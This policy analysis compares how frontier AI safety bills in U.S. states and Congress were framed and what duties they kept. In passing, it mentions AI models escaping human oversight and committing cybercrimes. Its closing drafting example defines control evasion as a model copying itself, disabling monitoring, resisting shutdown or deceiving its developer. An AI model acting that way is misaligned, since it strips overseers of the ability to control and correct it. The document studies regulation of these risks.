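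One passage in Newsom's SB 1047 veto message does support reframing. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which he said addressed "specific, known risks". A governor who prefers to regulate harms that have already occurred may respond well to a bill about fraud or outages. But he later signed SB 53, which covers harms that have not yet happened.

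#### How opponents described the bills

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 over concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Nancy Pelosi, the former U.S. House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that it would harm the American AI ecosystem.

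Some critics did attack SB 1047's premise of catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of scholars who rejected the bill's justifications is the best evidence that framing hurt it. But the account doesn't show that those scholars influenced Newsom, who accepted much of the premise in his veto message.

Opponents of SB 53 mostly objected to its duties. In a joint letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and criticised the rules on whistleblowers and trade secrets. They also appealed to catastrophic risk, arguing that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models" because it exempted small developers.

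### Other explanations for SB 53

At least four things besides wording changed between the two bills:

- Newsom had his own experts. After the veto he set up a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener used the report as the basis for SB 53, so the governor received a bill that drew on advice he had commissioned.
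- Anthropic formally supported SB 53. Its letter said the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous attempt and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety and disclosure.
- The rules had become easier for industry to accept. Several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the bill mostly made their existing practice compulsory.
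- The duties were lighter. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* makes a similar point in its headline.

These explanations are connected. The working group recommended transparency partly in response to the fight over SB 1047, and Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the duties had changed. We can't measure each explanation's effect separately from only two bills.

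The 2025 changes to California's bill show what the negotiators were willing to trade. The July version required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee passed that version 10–0. Later amendments dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed both the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and whistleblower protection for contractors.

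The catastrophic language stayed in the bill through all of these changes. The amendments even merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. If the wording had been the main obstacle, the negotiators would probably have changed it, since the sponsors would have lost less by doing that than by giving up audits.

On 11 September, after the concessions, the committee still listed five organisations as opposed and four as opposed unless amended, although it warned that some might not have had time to update their positions.

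The catastrophic language did not prevent a broad coalition either. The bill's registered supporters included the Existential Risk Observatory, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, even though its central definition referred to catastrophe. Some may have cared mainly about the whistleblower protections or the public computing cluster. Familiar language might still make coalitions easier to build, as advocates of reframing expect.

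#### Audits came back as a voluntary scheme

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits that state law requires.

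SB 813 creates the qualified organisations that a future audit mandate would need, but it does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The 2025 drafters delayed audits until 2030 because of concern about a new industry, which SB 813 partly addresses.

McNerney justified the law by warning that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws despite this warning. The scheme's lighter demands are one likely reason, but OpenAI's position on regulation may also have changed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create separate California standards.

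### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path, except that the governor negotiated changes to the passed bill and signed it instead of vetoing it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Developers had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

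Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. Neither account gives warnings about catastrophe as a reason for the changes.

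Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the final terms:

- The thresholds for training compute and revenue are the same as California's.
- Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of internal risk assessments every three months.
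- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can issue further rules on reporting and publication.

The final law no longer bans releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. According to MultiState, it also has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, both of which were in earlier drafts.

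In New York, as in California, the language about danger became more explicit while the duties shrank. The bill's central term changed from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk", and the number of deaths or injuries needed to reach it fell from 100 to just over 50. The definition also covers a model that evades its developer's control, but New York adds the circular condition that evasion counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer's lawyers could use this condition to argue that a particular case of evasion does not qualify.

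The most interesting part for someone drafting a similar law is New York's choice of regulator. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and already makes them report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so New York got an experienced regulator and a familiar deadline without changing the law's justification. The new office can also issue rules to strengthen reporting later, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services largely lacks. A drafter can get some of the practical benefits of a familiar legal model while still naming catastrophic risk.

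### Colorado's consumer protection law

Colorado's SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was a demanding AI law with an ordinary justification. It was part of the state's Consumer Protection Act and aimed to prevent discrimination when companies used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers and companies using the systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Companies using them also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact.

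Colorado's AI Act never took effect. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and enforcement was on hold, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. On 14 May the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports.

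Musk cautiously supported SB 1047, which focused on mass casualties, but his company later fought a consumer protection law. Companies seem to judge a bill mainly by its effect on their own business, so a familiar justification will not necessarily make them easier to persuade.

#### What the replacement requires

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls it narrower than its predecessor but still significant for the companies it covers. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results.

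*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the main duties under Colorado's new AI law. A company must tell people before it uses an automated system to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a "meaningful human review". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

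These are mostly rights to information and review after the fact. The 2024 law tried to make companies look for discrimination before it happened. The framing is still consumer protection, but much of the preventive work is no longer required.

The lighter law still has critics. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind future enforcement. At the same stage, consumer and children's groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pressed for stronger rules.

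#### Why California's law lasted and Colorado's did not

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with its duties intact, while Colorado's SB 205 was scrapped before it took effect. The catastrophic frame did better than the consumer frame, but a simpler explanation for the difference is which companies each law covered. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of very large developers, many of which were already doing what it requires. SB 205 applied to ordinary companies that used AI for hiring or lending, and each of them had a reason to complain to a legislator.

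This is a weakness of ordinary frames. A bill about catastrophic risk naturally covers only the few companies that build the most capable models. Consumer harms happen wherever companies use AI, so a consumer bill tends to cover many more businesses and create more opponents. A drafter who uses consumer language for a frontier bill should limit coverage to frontier developers and say so in the first section.

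### Chatbots and children

Child safety scores well in message tests, and California has tried that framing in two bills, one light and one strict. Newsom acted on both on 13 October 2025.

He signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, designed to hold human-like conversations and meet users' social needs. Companies that run them must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it is a person. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also have the chatbot remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their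 actual damages, whichever is greater.

The bill passed the Assembly 59–1 and the Senate 33–3, a better result than either frontier bill got. Its sponsors still had to drop some of the duties it placed on companies. Earlier versions would have restricted reward features designed to keep users engaged and required companies to report how often their chatbots had brought up suicide.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom said he supported the bill's goal but feared that its broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on these products for minors.

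The child-safety frame probably helped SB 243 attract votes, and the private lawsuits SB 243 allows are a stronger remedy than anything in SB 53. But the frame did not save AB 1064, which could have kept a product off the market, even though child safety is a much more familiar justification than extinction. Of these examples, AB 1064 is the closest to a frontier bill that could stop releases, because both would restrict access to a product before it hurts someone.

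SB 243 also shows that a popular law about chatbots may do little for frontier safety. None of its duties concerns dangerous capabilities, so a developer could comply fully while its model helped someone make a pathogen. The law would need a different regulator, reports and definitions to cover catastrophic risk, though an advocate could describe it as a first step towards frontier regulation.

### What these cases can and cannot show

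Four of Newsom's decisions allow a rough comparison of framing and duties, because the same governor made all of them:

| Justification | Demanding rule | Lighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
| Child safety | AB 1064, vetoed | SB 243, signed |

The strength of the rule predicts all four results, while the justification predicts none. With only four bills, however, this pattern could easily arise by chance. There are six ways to choose two bills out of four, so if the strength of the rule had no effect on which two Newsom vetoed, he would still have picked the two demanding ones one time in six. The bills were also famous before anyone compared them, so they are not a random sample.

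Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York then copied much of it. The two laws are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. The bills also came from legislatures where Democrats hold large majorities, so they are weak evidence of what would persuade a Republican legislature.

Illinois may be an exception to the pattern of weak duties. 葉 reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act that requires annual independent audits. If so, Illinois has enacted the audit duty that California removed, under a title that openly refers to safety. The same article wrongly describes the RAISE Act as a chatbot law, so a drafter should check the Illinois statute before relying on this account.

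California and New York both passed frontier AI laws that name catastrophic risk, which is reasonable evidence against the claim that legislators will reject such laws. The cases are weaker evidence that the laws passed because their duties were lighter, since expert advice, company positions and the state of AI changed at the same time.

The bills provide almost no evidence on whether reliability wording would have saved the stronger duties, since nobody offered the governors the same audits or release ban with an engineering justification. A sponsor could test this by introducing a bill with SB 1047's duties and a findings section about system failures. Colorado's law is probably the closest existing attempt. Its duty of reasonable care had an ordinary consumer justification, but the legislature still repealed the law before it took effect.

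## What happened in Congress in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law, although senior members of both parties had begun to speak openly about catastrophe. Lawmakers still disagreed about how much to require of developers, who should test their models, and whether to preempt state laws such as those in California and New York.

### 2025: state laws, testing and liability

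The first large fight came in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into their budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that do not affect federal spending or revenue. So Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband.

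Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how tying the moratorium to broadband funding backfired. Campaign groups warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million meant for AI. Senate Republicans also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", but legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors still opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

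Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a weaker version of the moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned it after groups argued that a loophole would make Tennessee lose its protections for children and artists. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. IAPP covered the vote in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

This is the best federal example of ordinary concerns winning a vote on AI. Axios credits the result to arguments about broadband money, children, artists and consumer protection. But the campaigners were defending existing laws, and each senator could see what their own state would lose. A new duty on developers would not start with defenders like these. The "temporary pause" label is also a small reason not to expect much from renaming a policy, because opponents read the clause itself.

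#### Two ways to make developers answer for harm

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part. The requirement is close to licensing. The risks the bill covers include loss of control.

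The same month, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley proposed a different approach, the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as "products", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals could sue developers and deployers for harm. Like other product liability law, the bill needs no new regulator but mostly works after the harm has happened.

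Neither bill became law. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on theirs a year later. In October 2026, a House Democrat made a new liability proposal that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

#### The second attempt at preemption

Cruz promised to revive the moratorium, as Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reported in September 2025. Republicans in Congress then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which passed without it.

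A draft executive order leaked during that attempt. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes passages in which the drafters described California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. Advocates of reframing can fairly cite this, because the White House was attacking the law's justification as well as its burdens. But the drafters also blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as Colorado's, even though that law had an ordinary justification, protecting consumers from discrimination.

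### The House bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties in the draft. The main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The draft went further than SB 53 by requiring audits, which negotiators had removed from the California law.

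In exchange, the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" rather than preempted, but the bill makes no distinction between the two, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

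Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws.

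Timing strengthens his point. The cyber incident reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 was still unfinished in November 2026. If an AI regulator took as long to write its rules, a three-year ban on state laws would expire before the federal duties began. A drafter can prevent this gap by making the ban start only when the federal rules take effect, and only for the subjects they cover.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Some critics viewed it more favorably. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it "a good bill" in an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The House did not vote on it before the November election.

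### The Senate talks of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that his warning had jolted some lawmakers into action. Gold's sources thought that only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader), and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were drafting it.

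The proposal combined a duty of care with strong powers for the government. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters story, gives the terms under discussion:

- Developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they had.
- The secretary could send government auditors to test the products.
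- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

Nobody published a text of the bill, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". If the bill had matched these reports, it would have been stronger in some respects than California's vetoed SB 1047, which let the developer decide whether to release a model.

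The senators described the purpose in terms of severe danger. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race. Klobuchar spoke of "commonsense guardrails" and government oversight of the greatest risks.

Their agreement was narrower than it sounds, because two senators can both support action on catastrophic risk while thinking of different models, tests and incidents. Cruz's phrase covers a model that helps someone make a weapon, but not one that escapes its developer's control, the danger that had alarmed many people after the Hugging Face incident that summer.

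#### Why the talks stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that his committee could consider the bill only after the election.

One disagreement was over how strong the rules should be, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Gold also reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had raised concerns publicly. Her agreement mattered because the committee had jurisdiction over the bill and the Senate needs 60 votes to pass most legislation.

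Another dispute was over who would run the safety tests, which Stan identified as the main fight. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This is a substantive choice that no justification for testing can settle, because a company can accept that catastrophe is possible and still want to choose its own testers.

President Trump gave Republicans little reason to compromise. On 14 September he said that existing powers were adequate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a post in which he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess.

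That left almost no time. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, had described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone by 16 September. The committee had also lost time earlier in the year when, according to Stan, Cruz cancelled a session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety legislation. A popular, familiar issue can therefore help build support for frontier safety, but it can also compete with it for a committee's time.

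Anthropic may also have been an obstacle. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. The item is probably from late October, which would mean the talks had resumed and then stopped again.

Nobody outside the talks can say how much each cause mattered, because most of the accounts come from unnamed aides and lobbyists. But the reported disputes among the negotiators were about what powers to grant and who would do the testing, not about whether to mention catastrophe.

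#### Other bills that month

Hawley and Blumenthal's campaign for their testing bill is the closest thing in Congress to an experiment in reframing. The bill was the same one they had introduced a year earlier, but their September 2026 letter to congressional leaders opened with AI agents hacking public websites and the havoc they could cause to "our cyber infrastructure". The letter also argued that Congress could not put off dealing with frontier risks. The new emphasis did not produce a vote before the recess, which began only about two weeks after the letter.

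Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave his AI safety bill a title that could belong to an ordinary corporate policy, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, also reports that the Senate passed Warner's health care cybersecurity bill. The next day Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

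A single objection shows that a committee chair still has reasons to want control of a bill's text when the bill uses familiar language about security or personal injury, but not that most senators opposed either bill.

Other members wanted to go further than the negotiators. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person can activate.

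### The disclosure bill

On 24 September, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford put forward a bill that would require certain AI companies to disclose information. The FTC would enforce it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The bill came out of worries about chatbots. In December 2025 the same four senators had written to eight AI companies after reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm in children, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In the text published by the Office of Senator Katie Britt, they also argued that the information they requested would help outside evaluators assess a model's risks. Their concern for child safety had led them to ask for something frontier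 advocates also want.

| | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophic harm | Transparency, after earlier letters about chatbots and children |
| Legal model | Duty of care, overseen by the Commerce Department and the courts | Consumer protection, enforced by the FTC |
| What developers must do | Take reasonable precautions and prove it on request | Disclose information |
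| Strongest government power | Block a release | Enforce the disclosure rules |
| Position at the end of September | No published text, talks stalled | Announced with two sponsors from each party |

The disclosure bill protects far less against catastrophe. A developer could accurately report that its model gives useful help with pathogens, then legally release it. Under the other draft, the government could have asked why the developer thought the release was reasonable, tested the model and tried to stop the release.

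Disclosure would still help, because regulators and courts have difficulty judging a developer's precautions without knowing what they are. The two bills could work together, with disclosures providing evidence of whether a developer met its duty of care. The risk for safety advocates is that Congress passes only the disclosure bill and does nothing further.

An earlier bill had also relied on the FTC. In March 2026, members of both parties introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would make the largest developers disclose how they train their models, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, breaking the bill's rules would count as a violation of the FTC Act, with no new penalties. Industry had asked for a single national transparency rule to replace several state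 ones, so companies had their own reason to support this kind of bill.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

While the Senate was negotiating, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to its leaders about what any AI framework should contain. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

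AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute signed it. So did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which mainly work on other subjects. Advocates of reframing expect ordinary language to attract allies of this sort.

The letter's signatories complained that AI companies had released "products that endanger users", cited models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and appealed to national security. Each organisation could find its usual concern in the text, and none had to object to the sentence about existential risk. Other organisations may have declined to sign because of that sentence, but nobody has published a list of refusals.

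The signatories' demands were stronger than anything the states had passed. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and they wanted mandatory audits by independent evaluators. They also wanted federal law to be a floor that states could build on, which conflicted directly with the negotiators' plan to override state laws. They listed additional chatbot protections for children as important but not part of their minimum demands, even though some of them work mainly on children's issues.

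### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had long presented itself as the developer most in favour of regulation, and the bill's definitions closely follow California's catastrophic-risk law. But the bill would give the government only narrow powers.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model under the bill only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to reach SB 53's thresholds and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge before a model could be blocked.

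Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

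"Imminent" is probably the most damaging word in the draft. A capability test can show that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but not that anyone is about to make one. A judge could reasonably find the risk severe and foreseeable but not imminent, and allow the release. Commerce could argue that the planned release itself makes the danger imminent, but a drafter should not leave such an important question to litigation. The clause could instead refer to a substantial risk if the developer releases the model.

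The draft requires outside evaluations but sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so strengthening the requirements would take another act of Congress.

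At the same time, the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law, and said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Hashim found that Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that break containment and AI that automates AI research. A bill written around consumers or outages would probably omit these subjects, so the focus on catastrophic risk did affect what Anthropic covered.

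Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft translated the company's existing policy ideas for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that a bill offered as a starting point sets expectations for the final deal, so a weak opening text matters even if the company would accept a stronger one.

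### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, who expects a lot of activity and sees bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports.

The change of majority affects how the parties bargain more than the terms they use. Cantwell is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, and in October she published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360. Democrats generally favour heavier regulation than Republicans, although Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found divisions within both parties. Democrats can now set the agenda, but most bills will still need 60 votes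 in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

House members have also announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, founded by Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and by Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill. A caucus is informal and cannot advance a bill by itself, but it can recruit co-sponsors and give members a common set of proposals. Whitesides promised "commonsense guardrails" against the most serious risks and described safe, secure and controllable AI as the way to benefit from the technology. This moderate framing still includes control and is close to how Newsom presented SB 53.

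Some doubt that Congress will produce a result. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, argued that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. His objection would also apply to a reliability bill that an industry body drafted.

### What this does to the case for reframing

The federal record weakens the argument that catastrophic language keeps frontier safety off the agenda. The White House dismissed such language as speculation in 2025, but Cruz, Cantwell, Anthropic and a coalition that included consumer and family groups all used it in the autumn of 2026. Dramatic events were a major reason, so the same language might have failed in a quieter year.

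The strongest proposals and Anthropic's weak one were all justified by catastrophic risk, but they differed in what they required. Keeping that justification therefore does not protect a requirement from being weakened, and dropping it does not necessarily weaken the requirement.

Trump's position is the best remaining argument for reframing, because he rejected the catastrophic premise outright and his signature matters more than any one legislator's vote. A bill about cyberattacks or faulty products would avoid his "hoax" objection. But in the same post he complained that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy, and he had said existing powers were enough. Both objections would apply to a mandatory audit however it was framed.

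Framing requirements in ordinary terms has not made strong duties easy to pass in Congress either. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that the House's child safety package lacked Senate support largely because it omitted a duty of care. The Senate was debating the same kind of obligation for frontier developers, and Congress was divided over it even when it was meant to protect children. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly have passed before the election concerned consumers' electricity bills, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

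Reframing could matter more in preemption. The House draft would not have preempted state laws on the use of AI, and Anthropic's draft exempts child safety and civil rights laws. Under either text, a state's frontier safety act would be at risk, while a consumer or child safety act might survive. State drafters therefore have a legal reason, separate from public opinion, to write some protections as consumer or child safety law. To survive, such a law would have to govern how companies offer AI to people in the state, which is a different obligation from testing a model before anyone uses it. Changing the title would not be enough, because a court would look at what the law regulates.

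## Checking a reworded requirement for lost substance

Courts and compliance officers work mainly from a law's duties and definitions. A drafter who rewords a requirement should therefore compare the original and reworded texts clause by clause, answering the same eight questions about each text and quoting the words that support each answer.

| Question | Warning signs in the new text |
|---|---|
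| Who is covered? | A revenue threshold in place of a compute threshold, which leaves out a well-funded company with few sales |
| What triggers the duty? | A shorter list of harms, or an event where the old text had a capability |
| Does it act before or after harm? | "Causes" or "results in" where the old text had "could" |
| Who sets the standard? | A standard that the developer writes for itself |
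| Who verifies compliance? | An evaluator that the developer picks, or nobody |
| Can anyone stop a release? | A fine or recall in place of a refusal, or a condition such as "imminent" |
| Do models used only inside a company count? | "Offer", "consumer" or "place on the market" |
| What are the penalties? | A low cap, or fines that apply only after an injury |

Reworded requirements often lose substance in their definitions, as with SB 53's gap on stolen model weights. The choice of verb also matters, since a developer that must "describe its approach" to outside testing can comply by writing that it does none.

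The answers should not be added into a score, because a rule can keep seven of the eight features and still do nothing about a danger if its trigger no longer includes that danger.

### One rule rewritten three ways

Suppose a bill contains this rule:

> A developer may not release a frontier model, or use one inside the company for more than 30 days, until an evaluator chosen by the regulator has tested whether the model can evade its developer's control. The regulator may prohibit release or further use if the results show an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is 3% of annual revenue.

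The bill defines evading control as a model copying itself to outside computers, disabling monitoring, resisting shutdown, or deceiving the developer in order to do any of these. The word "can" matters most, because it means the evaluator must find out what the model is able to do when someone deliberately tries to elicit these behaviors.

A sponsor who wanted a reliability rule might write:

> A developer may not put a frontier model into service until an accredited laboratory has confirmed that it performs within its published specification and that staff can shut it down within five minutes. The regulator may keep a model out of service until it passes.

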